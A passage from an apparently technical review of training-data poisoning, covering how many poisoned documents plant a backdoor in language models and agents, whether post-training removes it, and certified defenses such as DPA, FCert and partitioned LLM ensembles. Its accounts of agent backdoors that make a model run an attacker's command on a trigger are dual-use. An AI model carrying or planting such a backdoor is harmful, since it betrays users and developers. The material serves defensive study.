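For the rare string, 1.8% of attempts succeeded, but 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the choice of measure changes the result almost sixfold. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, about 44% of them would have produced the command at least once. The successes were therefore concentrated on a small group of prompts.

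Post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded at least once on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The simulated safety training in the earlier experiments was much more effective, probably because it targeted the planted behavior directly. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agent to use tools and avoid harmful answers in general, and their attack budget was also much larger.

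Larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. With the ordinary trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so the poison was no more diluted in the larger models' training data. Greater dilution might have offset their ability to learn from few examples.

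### What happens with fewer documents

A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in these experiments, because each document had only about 200 tokens. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller numbers of documents with the rare string and the largest model. After all post-training, the attack succeeded at least once on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. They ran each setting only once and attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance.

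They present the result for 2,500 documents as evidence that the backdoor persists even when the poison is 0.0005% of the training data. The model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison had some effect. But with the trigger, the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and the success rate of a single attempt was 0.07%. The attack failed by the standards of the other experiments in this section.

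With 250 documents, the ASR after post-training was zero in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both triggers. This is consistent with the earlier success of Souly and colleagues with 250 documents, because theirs had 420,000 tokens in total and those in the agent experiments had about 50,000. The run with 2,500 documents is the closest match in tokens, with about 500,000. Its remaining differences from the earlier experiments are the behavior, the trigger and the post-training.

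The runs with fewer documents vary too much to locate a threshold. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, had at least one success on 20.8% of prompts containing the rare string. At the same model size, the rate averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. The poison's share was also higher in the second case, so neither the count nor the share explains the lower rate. For the more dangerous ordinary trigger, the largest model failed with 250 documents and succeeded with 500,000. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the number an attacker needs could lie anywhere in that range.

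### When the share matters instead

The success of a poisoning attack can depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned samples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found this in *Phantom Transfer* for an attack that changes a model's opinions without any trigger.

The effect of poison on a model's general quality also depends on the poison's share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text when a share *ε* of their training tokens is corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* varied with model size and training length. Their theory explains why *a* need not be a whole number. They didn't measure whether a backdoor works, and their theory doesn't predict how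 many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

A plausible reason for the difference is that clean data rarely contradicts a backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, a billion more clean documents contain no example of the correct response to it. An attack without a trigger has to change the model's behavior on ordinary inputs, and the clean data contains many examples that counteract that change. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

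### A theory of the backdoor budget

Seddik and Seddik calculate how the share of poison an attacker needs depends on the trigger's strength. Their model has two classes of data points, each scattered around its own center. The attacker controls a share *π* of one class, moves those points a distance *α* in a fixed direction and gives them the wrong label. This displacement is the trigger, and a larger *α* makes it stronger but also easier to notice. For each *π*, they look for the smallest *α* that achieves a chosen ASR.

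A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The poison tilts these weights toward the trigger direction by an amount proportional to *πα*, where *π* is the share of poison and *α* is the strength of the trigger. Adding the trigger to a test input then moves it by *α* in that direction, so the total effect on its score is proportional to *πα*². If the share of poison falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times as strong to have the same effect.

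Neural networks can also learn new features from their training data. Seddik and Seddik model this by adding a term that squares the input's position along one direction, which they assume training has aligned with the trigger. The poison creates a trigger detector whose strength is proportional to *πα*², and the detector responds to the square of the displacement. The total effect is proportional to *πα*⁴, so an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger than networks with fixed features at every share of poison.

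In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of *π*. So if the share of poison is small enough to be hard to find in the data, it also barely lowers accuracy in an ordinary evaluation.

The theory is stated in shares, but they are easy to convert. The number of poisoned samples *b* is proportional to *πn*, where *n* is the size of the training set. Keeping the effect constant then gives

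*b* ∝ *n*/*α*² for a linear classifier

*b* ∝ *n*/*α*⁴ for a model that learns features

With a fixed trigger, the number of poisoned samples needed grows in proportion to the training set size *n*, both for a linear classifier and for a model that learns features. The number stays constant only if the trigger's strength grows in proportion to the square root of *n* for the linear classifier, or the fourth root of *n* for the model that learns features. For example, if an attack on a model that learns features needed 250 poisoned documents in a training set of 12 billion tokens, it would need about 5,400 in a set of 260 billion, which is about 22 times as large. With a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, 250 would still be enough.

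Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor language models. It helps explain why networks that learn features are easier to backdoor than linear models, but it doesn't predict a constant number for the experiments, in which the trigger stayed the same while the training set grew. Larger models might recognize the same trigger more clearly, which would effectively strengthen it, but that can't explain the runs with 600 million parameters, where only the amount of clean text changed. The theory predicts that the required number would increase fourfold across those runs, but the measured increase was less than a factor of 2.5.

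The way the theory treats training may explain the mismatch. It assumes that the classifier fits an unlimited supply of data as well as possible, so only the proportions of clean and poisoned samples can matter. A language model trains for a limited number of steps and may see each document only once. If learning a backdoor takes a certain number of steps that include poison, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the number of poisoned samples could matter even when their share is tiny. No theory yet derives the constant number of poisoned samples from this process.

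### Why every figure is an upper bound

The next table compares the main experiments on language models. The "failed" column includes attacks that had a measurable effect but missed the criterion or succeeded on very few prompts.

| Target behavior | Training data | Success criterion | Failed | Highest success or smallest working budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining, 6 to 260 billion tokens | Perplexity rises by more than 50, before post-training | 100 documents | 250 documents |
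| Switch to German | Fine-tuning, 1,000 to 100,000 examples | ASR above 80% | Fewer than 50 samples at the main learning rate | 50 to 90 samples; 20 at a high learning rate |
| Sending credentials to an attacker | Fine-tuning, 795 to 3,181 benign examples | ASR of at least 90% | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples, depending on the seed |
| Running an attacker's program, ordinary trigger | Pretraining, 100 billion tokens | At least one success in 32 attempts, after post-training | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents (92.7% of prompts) |
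| Running an attacker's program, rare string | Pretraining, 100 billion tokens | At least one success in 32 attempts, after post-training | 2,500 and 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents (10.5% of prompts) |

The budgets in the last column, like any attack budget, are only upper bounds on how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. The experiments tested only a few budgets, and none searched systematically for the most efficient poison.

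In the agent experiments, the success rate depended heavily on the design of the attack. Hu and colleagues tried two designs for the poisoned documents, and all the figures above come from the stronger one. With the same model, the same ordinary trigger and the same 0.1% of the data, the stronger design succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the weaker one on only 3.2%. If they had tried only the weaker design, they might have concluded that 0.1% was far too little. Similarly, a better attack might have succeeded in the experiments that failed with 100 documents or with fewer than 750 examples.

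An upper bound also applies only to the conditions tested. The 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor that produces gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not post-trained. An attacker may need more for a finished assistant, because post-training may remove the backdoor, or for a more complicated behavior, such as sending credentials to the attacker. Even for gibberish, the largest of the 72 models learned from 260 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the text in Dolma, so it is an extrapolation to assume that 250 documents would be enough for larger training sets.

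## How large is the gap on the same model, and what causes it?

On a single certified ensemble, a working attack may need less than ten times or more than 300 times the highest budget the defense can certify, depending on the trigger. The evidence comes from Wang and Feizi's attacks on DPA itself, so both budgets refer to the same training procedure and lie on either side of the same threshold. This would not be true if a DPA certificate were compared with an attack on an ordinary network.

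### Attacks on DPA beyond its certified budget

Wang and Feizi trained a single network and a DPA ensemble of 16 base models on poisoned versions of low-resolution ImageNet and measured the ASR on both. They varied the number of poisoned images and the trigger, which ranged from a large visible patch to a single pixel. With 16 partitions, DPA can certify at most 8 changes, or 4 altered images, since each altered image counts as two changes. All the attacks below far exceed that limit.

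| Trigger | Poisoned images | Multiple of the ceiling | Average per partition | ASR, single network | ASR, DPA ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 32 | 8 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| Large patch | 384 | 96 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 320 | 80 | 67.36% | 0.35% |

With the large patch and 32 poisoned images, eight times the ceiling, the attack still failed on more than three quarters of the triggered images. With 384 poisoned images, the ensemble gave almost no protection. The one-pixel trigger hardly affected the ensemble even at 320 times the ceiling, although the same poison made the attack succeed against the single network on two thirds of the inputs.

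Even 0.35% probably overstates the one-pixel attack's effect. The validation set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 categories, so a clean model that spread its answers evenly would put 0.1% of images into the attacker's category.

The certified budget is the same for both triggers because it must hold against every possible attack. How far an actual attack must exceed that budget depends on how easily the base models learn the trigger. A defender can't choose the attacker's trigger, so the one-pixel result doesn't justify treating a budget of 4 altered images as if it were 1,281.

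The ceiling is also a generous estimate of the certified budgets of individual images, which Wang and Feizi didn't report. A base model in this ensemble is right about 10.9% of the time, so the average image gets 1.7 correct votes out of 16. If all of those votes went to the 18.3% of images that the ensemble classifies correctly, those images would average 9.5 correct votes. A DPA budget is at most half the winner's votes, so their average budget would be below five changes, or about two altered images. The true average must be lower, because some correct votes go to images that the ensemble gets wrong.

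Some of the ensemble's resistance may reflect poor learning overall, since it was only about a third as accurate as the single network. Base models that learn to recognize cats poorly may also learn a single-pixel trigger poorly. A more accurate ensemble, with more data for each base model, might learn weak triggers more easily.

### Other tests, and a misleading one

Other researchers have attacked partition-based ensembles. Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) evaluated several defenses in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, and Wang and Feizi discuss their results for DPA and Finite Aggregation. Many of those defenses improved robustness but disadvantaged particular groups in the data. Partitioning could plausibly have this effect, since each partition may contain only a few examples from a rare group. For language models, Ghitu and Wicker (2026)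 report in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that partition-based ensembles cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%.

A malware experiment by Zhang and colleagues appears to show a much worse result for DPA. They altered 0.1% of the 600,000 training examples in EMBER, using a trigger that changes three features of a program to make the model classify malware as harmless. The attack succeeded on 67.16% of triggered malware without a defense and on 33.91% with a DPA ensemble of 3,000 base models. For DPA, as for PECAN, they counted a wrong answer as a success only if its certificate covered the poison.

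Under that way of counting, the poison can't have caused those errors. The attacker altered 600 examples, which is 1,200 changes in symmetric difference. In a task with two classes, certifying a budget of 1,200 requires at least 2,700 of the 3,000 votes to agree. The altered examples could have affected at most 1,200 partitions, so at least 1,500 base models trained without any poison also classified the malware as harmless. By the DPA theorem, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same wrong answer. The trigger alone caused the errors, as in an evasion attack.

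Zhang and colleagues are right that DPA doesn't stop this attack, but the 33.91% doesn't measure how much poison DPA can withstand. The same reasoning applies to their test on two classes of CIFAR-10, where DPA reduced the attack's success rate on triggered images from 95.54% to 6.21%.

Their results for PECAN do show that many predictions stay correct under attack without a sufficient certificate. On the triggered malware, PECAN gave no sufficient certificate for 68.35% of inputs. When the researchers had it classify those inputs anyway, its accuracy on all the triggered malware was 74.53%, so it was right on about two thirds of the uncertified inputs. Without a defense, the model was right on only 32.84% of the triggered malware. However, a PECAN certificate also requires a proof against the trigger for each vote, so some of the gap between certified and actual accuracy comes from that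 step rather than from the poisoning bound.

### Scattered poison explains little of the gap

DPA's proof assumes the attacker can place every poisoned sample in the partition where it does the most damage. An attacker who leaves placement to the hash function wastes some samples, because they land in partitions whose base models already vote for the attacker's class, either because of earlier poisoning or without any.

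The ensemble with 36 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 4 for other classes illustrates the size of this effect. If one sample is enough to control a base model, as the proof assumes, an attacker who chooses the partitions needs 14 samples to change the answer to "dog". If the samples land in random partitions, each newly reached partition reduces the lead of "cat" by 1.52 votes on average, and some partitions receive more than one sample. The attacker then needs about 22 samples, roughly one and a half times as many.

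Scattering explains even less of the ImageNet results. When 32 poisoned images fall at random into 16 partitions, about 14 partitions receive at least one. If a single image could control a base model, the attacker would have about 14 of the 16 votes, and the ASR would be close to 100% instead of 22.51%. With 1,281 images, practically every partition receives dozens. Most of the ensemble's resistance must therefore come from base models that trained on poisoned images but didn't learn the backdoor well enough to vote for the attacker's category.

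### Poisoning overfitting

Wang and Feizi attribute this resistance mainly to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which a base model fits the few poisoned images in its partition without learning to respond to the trigger on other images.

Partitioning makes this more likely, although it doesn't change the poison's share of the data. For the large patch, 32 images out of 1.28 million is 0.0025%, and so is two out of the 80,000 in an average partition. But a network trained on only two poisoned images can memorize them as exceptions. When there are 32, the patch is the most obvious feature they share, and learning to recognize it is an easier way to fit them all.

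This protection fails when each base model receives enough poisoned images to generalize from. For the large patch, an average of two per partition was usually too few, and 24 was enough. For the single pixel, 80 per partition was too few, while 1,281 were enough for the single network on most inputs. Models learn a conspicuous trigger from fewer examples, so partitioning protects less against it.

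The protection also depends on how the attacker distributes the poison across partitions. If several base models received most of it, they might learn the trigger even though the average per partition was low. The ImageNet ensemble would be especially vulnerable, because its votes are spread over so many categories that a few votes could often be enough for the attacker's category to win. On GTSRB, the attacker would have to change many more votes, because the 50 base models often agree almost unanimously.

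The number of poisoned images in a model's training set doesn't fully explain the ASR either. With 384 poisoned images, each base model received about 24 on average and the ensemble's ASR was 97%, whereas 32 in the full training set gave the single network an ASR of only 70%. A base model has a sixteenth of the clean data, which may make the trigger stand out more, and the attacker needs only some of the votes. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

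### What a stronger base model would add to the budget

The effect of resistant base models on the budget is easy to calculate. Suppose that no base model changes its vote on a given input unless its partition contains at least *q* changes. To overturn a prediction with a DPA budget of *r*, an attacker must turn at least *r* + 1 votes, which takes at least *q* changes each. The prediction is therefore safe against

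*q*(*r* + 1) − 1

changes. With *q* = 1, this is the ordinary DPA budget. For the cat photograph, *r* is 13, so if every base model could withstand nine changes and gave way only at ten, the budget would rise from 13 to 139.

In practice *q* differs between attacks and between base models, and an attacker could concentrate on the weakest models. DPA uses *q* = 1 because no one has proved a higher value for the networks in these ensembles. The ImageNet experiments suggest that typical values are higher, but they don't provide that proof, because they cover only two kinds of trigger and their poison wasn't designed for particular base models.

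### Weak attacks widen the gap from the other side

The attacks on the ensemble were not optimized against it. The poison had to work on all triggered images at once, and it was designed without regard to how the hash assigns samples to partitions. An attack designed for one image and one known assignment might need far fewer samples. In the agent experiments described earlier, the design of the poisoned documents determined whether an attack succeeded or nearly failed, so the failure at 1,281 images may be due more to a weak attack than to DPA's robustness.

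Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to suspect that existing attacks are weaker than they could be. If their lethal dose conjecture is correct and DPA's base models learn from as little data as possible, DPA's certified budget is within a constant factor of the best robustness that any defense can achieve. A DPA ensemble's true threshold could therefore exceed its certified budget by no more than that factor. Any larger gap between the certified budget and the budgets of working attacks would mean that better attacks exist.

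We can't yet tell from this argument how much of a 320-fold gap comes from the attack. The constant could be large, and the networks in the ImageNet experiment were probably far from the most data-efficient learners possible. The result is also still a conjecture. Even so, it makes it risky to assume that the true threshold is close to the smallest budget at which today's attacks work.

### Two meanings of "tight"

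Researchers call a certificate tight if no larger one is possible given the information the proof uses. DPA's certificate is tight for the worst possible base model, but it may not be tight for the networks a defender actually trains.

The DPA theorem of Levine and Feizi applies to any deterministic training method. One such method could check whether its partition contains a particular photograph. If it does, the method would produce a model that labels every image "dog", and otherwise it would train a normal network. If the ensemble with 36 votes for "cat" and 10 for "dog" were trained this way, an attacker could add the photograph to 14 of the partitions whose models vote "cat" and change the result to 24 to 22 for "dog". No correct proof could therefore certify 14 changes for this ensemble. A proof that uses only the votes must give the same budget to an ensemble of ordinary networks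 with the same votes.

Ghitu and Wicker extend DPA to text generation. Their method calculates the smallest number of changes to the training data that could make an ensemble produce a particular harmful word. They state that this bound is tight if changing one sample lets the attacker choose a base model's vote.

Certificates based on random subsamples and noise have the same limitation. The framework of Rose and Oprea reduces the base models to three numbers, which are the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and all the other classes. Call these shares *θ* before poisoning and *ζ* after it. The framework then solves a small optimization problem:

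minimize *ζ*<sub>winner</sub> − *ζ*<sub>runner-up</sub>, subject to *D*(*ζ*, *θ*) ≤ *τ*

Here *D* is an *f*-divergence between the two sets of shares, and *τ* limits how far the attacker can shift the distribution of the randomized data. If the smallest possible lead isn't negative, the prediction is certified.

This test is exact for the whole set of base learners with the observed vote shares, so its certificate can be loose for a particular learner. Two defenses that both vote 72% to 20% would get the same certificate, even if one used networks that learn a trigger from a single image and the other used networks that need a hundred. The certificate can also be loose because *τ* may be only an upper bound on what the attacker can do to the randomized data.

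A certificate is tight for the defender's actual training procedure only if an attack that makes one more change than the certificate covers succeeds against that procedure. Showing tightness requires both a proof and a matching attack.

### A defense with a matching attack

Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, prove this kind of tightness for few-shot classification, where a user has only a few labeled examples of each class. Their defense, FCert, relies on a large pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. FCert never trains or adjusts this model. It classifies an image in three steps:

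1. It measures the distance between the feature vector of the test image and that of each labeled example.
2. For each class, it discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest.
3. It returns the class with the smallest average.

Suppose there are five labeled cats and five labeled dogs, and FCert discards the two largest and two smallest distances in each class, leaving only the middle one. If the distances to the cats are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and those to the dogs are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the middle distances are 3 and 6, so FCert answers "cat".

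An attacker who can poison two examples can't change this answer. If both are cats, the middle cat distance rises to at most 5, which is still below 6. If both are dogs, the middle dog distance falls no lower than 4, which is still above 3. With one of each, the middle cat distance is at most 4 and the middle dog distance is at least 5. But if the attacker poisons three cats, most of the cat distances are false and the attacker can raise the middle one above 6. The certified budget is two and an attack with three succeeds, so three is the smallest number of poisoned examples that can change the answer.

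By the general theorem, some attack with one example more than the certified budget always changes the prediction or produces a tie. The proof can be this precise because there is no training to analyze. A poisoned example changes only its own distance, and FCert combines the distances with a simple formula, so an attacker can actually produce the formula's worst case.

FCert also certified more than bagging and DPA in the FCert paper's experiments. The paper explains that the older methods were designed for training from scratch and don't take advantage of the high-quality feature vectors. This supports the view that some of the slack in DPA comes from ignoring how the learner works.

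The size of the pretrained model doesn't limit the method. The experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. But the certificate covers only the labeled examples, normally 25 (five for each of five classes). It assumes that the attacker can't alter the pretrained model, so it doesn't cover an attacker who had poisoned some of the 400 million pairs.

### Exact certification when the model is trained

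For models trained by gradient steps, the exact method of Sosnin and colleagues can show whether the gap comes from weak attacks or a loose proof. Their solver gives a range for the worst possible damage, from what the best attack found so far achieves up to a certified limit. The earlier attacks were weak if a better search finds one that reaches the limit, and the earlier proof was loose if a more careful calculation lowers the limit to match the best known attack.

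The researchers tracked the upper limit and the best attack found while solving one problem with the Iris dataset, a collection of flower measurements. The model was a single linear layer trained on 80 flowers, and the attacker could replace any eight of them. Tightening the mathematical description of the problem lowered the upper limit faster but barely improved the attacks. When the researchers added a search that retrains the model on many candidate poisoned sets, the solver quickly found strong attacks and proved much sooner that it had found the best one.

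They also compared their results with those of existing approximate methods, including Abstract Gradient Training. On these small problems, the approximate methods could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in any setting, so any accuracy the exact solver guaranteed was robustness they had failed to certify. The researchers attribute the zeros to the small training sets, so the approximations are not necessarily this loose on larger ones, such as the medical scans described earlier.

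The exact method is feasible only for very small models. All the experiments used a single linear layer with at most ten input features and between 80 and 320 training samples. For label flips, the retraining search can sometimes prove an attack is optimal by trying every possibility, but only for up to about four flips. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six.

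Networks with hidden layers are much harder because the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit, on each sample at each training step, to record whether the unit was active. A small network with 100 hidden units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100 samples, would need 10 million of these variables. The ImageNet networks are far too large for this method, so nobody can yet say how much of their gap comes from the proof and how much from the attacks.

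Partitioned ensembles may avoid part of this problem because each base model learns from little data. In the largest MNIST ensemble, a base model has 20 training images, fewer than the 80 flowers in the Iris experiment. DPA also fixes the random seed for each partition, as exact certification requires. If a solver could prove that each base model withstands several poisoned images, the defender could use a *q* above 1 and certify a larger budget for the whole ensemble. The remaining obstacle is the base model, which on MNIST is a neural network with 784 input pixels rather than a linear layer with ten features.

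## Does the gap grow or shrink as training sets reach language-model size?

The gap shrinks if the attacker can add only a fixed number of samples, because a defender can split a larger training set into more partitions and still give each base model enough data. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, a larger training set doesn't shrink the gap. Even when the number of poisoned samples is fixed, certifying against 250 poisoned documents in a training set of 260 billion tokens would leave each base model with about 0.2% of the text.

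### How certified budgets scale

Suppose a training set has *N* samples and the winning class leads the runner-up by a share *g* of the votes. Ignoring ties and rounding, DPA certifies *gk*/2 changes with *k* base models, so certifying *b* changes takes *k* = 2*b*/*g* base models. Each of them can then have at most

*s* = *N*/*k* = *gN*/(2*b*)

samples. This is elementary arithmetic on the DPA formula, and Wang and colleagues derive an equivalent approximation. Bagging follows nearly the same rule as long as few subsamples contain poison. The calculations for language models below apply the rule to new cases and are not published results.

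If the attacker controls a fixed share *e* of the data, then *b* = *eN* and the size of the training set cancels out:

*s* = *g*/(2*e*)

Certifying a model against an attacker who controls 1% of the data limits each base model to 50 samples, even if the votes are unanimous. If the attacker controls 0.1%, the limit is 500. A training set a thousand times larger allows a thousand times as many base models, but each still learns from the same amount of data. Fifty samples can be enough for MNIST digits, but even 500 are too few for text. Five hundred documents as long as the poisoned ones in the 250-document experiments hold about 840,000 tokens, while the smallest training set in those experiments had 6 billion.

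If the attacker's count is fixed, *s* grows in proportion to *N*. For base models of a given quality, the certified budget then grows with the training set while the attack budget stays nearly constant. An ensemble that certifies 25 documents could certify 250 with ten times as much data and ten times as many base models. The defender could also use the extra data to train better base models, which agree more often, so the ensemble needs fewer partitions for the same certified budget.

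The lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues extends this tradeoff between data and robustness to every possible defense. Under the conjecture, if the best learner needs *n* clean samples, no defense can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*. The intuition is that *n* samples drawn at random from a set with that much poison would contain about one poisoned sample. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the easiest, the learner can already sort the inputs into *c* groups and only has to match labels to groups. It then needs a number of clean samples at least proportional to *c*, and an attacker can defeat any defense by poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/*c*. The other two tasks are memorizing unrelated labels and telling apart classes whose points scatter evenly around their centers. The conjecture remains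 unproven for real images and text.

### Certifying pretraining against 250 documents

Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents takes about 500 base models if their votes are unanimous. If the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues, which has 260 billion tokens, were split among them, each would get about 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single network trained on the full set.

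The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculated the ratio using three ways of counting parameters and found about 20 each time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a lower optimum of 10 to 12 on newer data. That ratio would allow base models of 43 to 52 million parameters, but the difference hardly matters here because they would still be at least 250 times smaller than the single network.

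Unanimity is also an optimistic assumption for text, where several continuations are often equally good. With a lead of half the votes, the defender would need 1,000 base models with 13 million parameters each, and with a lead of a fifth, 2,500 with about 5 million each.

Splitting the data this way reduces capability but doesn't require more compute. Training all 500 models would take about a five-hundredth of the compute needed for the single network, because each has a five-hundredth of the parameters and data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the compute needed to generate text with an ensemble is the sum of what its members need. Five hundred models with 26 million parameters each have 13 billion in total, so running them would take about as much compute as running the single network. The user would get the vote of 500 very small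 models, each trained on at most 0.2% of the text.

Larger training sets ease the problem. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train deployed models at the compute-optimal ratio, because smaller models trained on more text are cheaper to run. According to Kim and colleagues, current practice reaches 2,000 tokens per parameter. The table applies the rule to three training sets, assuming 250 inserted documents, unanimous votes and base models trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

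| Training set | Tokens per base model | Parameters per base model | Parameters to run for each generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters at 20 tokens each) | 0.52 billion | 26 million | 13 billion |
| 3 trillion tokens (Dolma) | 6 billion | 300 million | 150 billion |
| 26 trillion tokens (13 billion parameters at 2,000 tokens each) | 52 billion | 2.6 billion | 1.3 trillion |

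In the last row, each base model could be a reasonably capable language model, but running the ensemble would take a hundred times as much compute as running one network with 13 billion parameters. The row also depends on 250 documents still being the right number to cover at 26 trillion tokens, which is a hundred times the largest training set in the experiments.

The supply of web text is growing too slowly to solve the problem soon. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that it grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, the supply of text would take about 23 years to double.

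Defenders can instead train a better model on each partition. Kim and colleagues studied how to train the best language model from only 200 million tokens, less than half of what each base model gets in the first row. Standard training with repeated passes over the data eventually overfits. They prevented this with much stronger regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, and then averaged the outputs of several models trained on the same tokens. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result, even with unlimited compute.

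An ensemble of this kind has no certificate, because every member is trained on all the data and one poisoned document can affect them all. But a DPA base model can be the product of any deterministic training procedure, including an averaged ensemble trained on a single partition. If the gain carries over, a base model trained on 520 million tokens could perform like one conventionally trained on 2.7 billion, which is still only about 1% of the full training set. Running several models per partition would also multiply the compute needed for inference. Kim and colleagues reduce this compute by training one small model to imitate the ensemble, and in their test that model kept 83% of the improvement from averaging eight.

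### What the attacker needs and what the attacker can do

All these figures assume that the attacker inserts only 250 documents, the number used in one successful attack on an undefended network. A certificate has to cover as many documents as the attacker can insert. The agent backdoor described earlier used about 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens. To cover that many, a defender would need a million base models that all agree, each trained on 100,000 tokens. By the usual rule, that is enough data for a model with 5,000 parameters.

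Edits to existing pages are harder to certify against than new pages, because an altered document counts as two changes. An attacker could manipulate an estimated 0.27% of Dolma through Wikipedia. If the affected pages are also 0.27% of the documents, a certificate covering this attack would limit each base model to at most about 93 documents, however large Dolma became. A defender could avoid this limit by treating all of Wikipedia as one sample, so that poison there reaches only one base model, but the other models would then learn nothing from Wikipedia.

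In practice, a defender probably needs far fewer than 500 partitions to stop the gibberish attack. Splitting 250 poisoned documents across 500 partitions leaves an average of one for every two base models, and even 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor in the smallest model tested. A few dozen partitions might be enough, but DPA couldn't certify that, because its proof has to hold for the worst case.

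### Certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker certify only post-training, so they don't have to partition the pretraining data. They apply DPA to the post-training data, fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained language model on each partition. Because the model has already learned the language, each copy needs little data.

Generated text raises a difficulty that image labels don't. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees:

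- Stability means that no permitted poisoning changes any token of the output. The budget for a passage is the smallest budget of any of its tokens, so it tends to fall as the passage gets longer.
- Validity means that no permitted poisoning produces a particular harmful output. Other changes are allowed, including a harmless answer in different words.

Plain DPA voting provides stability. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker developed Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. The most efficient attack always takes a vote from whichever token leads and gives it to the target. Suppose 20 base models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 8 votes, "I" gets 7 and "That" gets 5, and the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Sure".

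| Votes moved to "Sure" | "Sorry" | "I" | "That" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The attacker needs six votes to put "Sure" ahead, so the validity budget is five, or four if "Sure" would win a tie. The stability budget is zero because moving one vote from "Sorry" to "I" changes the first word. That change is harmless, since both words can begin a refusal.

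Validity budgets are larger when the base models split their votes among several acceptable tokens. When the vote is unanimous, the two budgets are about equal, because any token an attacker promotes starts with zero votes. Neither budget can exceed half the base models, since any token with more than half the votes wins.

To certify against a longer harmful sentence, Ghitu and Wicker add its opening words to the prompt and calculate how many changes it would take to produce the next word. This is slow because every base model has to vote again at each token. Voting on five-token phrases takes a fifth as many rounds and gave similar guarantees in their tests. With longer phrases, though, base models may split their votes over slight differences in wording.

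### Tool calls: 0.5% of a fine-tuning set

Ghitu and Wicker's largest certified budgets are for an agent that chooses which external tool to call. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, on 50,000 examples of tool use split into 500 partitions of 100. For the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the training set to produce a different valid tool call. That is 0.5% of the examples and just under the ceiling of 250.

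The scaling rule gives the same figure, because an attacker who controls 0.5% of the data limits each base model to at most 1/(2 × 0.005) = 100 samples. The percentage applies to inserted or removed examples. Altered examples count double here too, so the median certificate covers 124 of them, or about 0.25% of the data.

This is formally a validity result, but it is close to a stability certificate for a 150-class classifier. Ghitu and Wicker limited the data to 150 tools and treated every valid call other than the ensemble's own choice as harmful. The near-unanimous votes therefore show that the base models agree on a tool, whether or not it is the right one. The ensemble chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. The 67% is not a certified accuracy, because the accuracy and the budgets are separate results.

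Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. With enough hardware to run them in parallel, the delay would fall to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned only the last three layers, so the base models could share the earlier ones. This made responses about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median fell to 163 changes.

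### Preference training: a budget of nine

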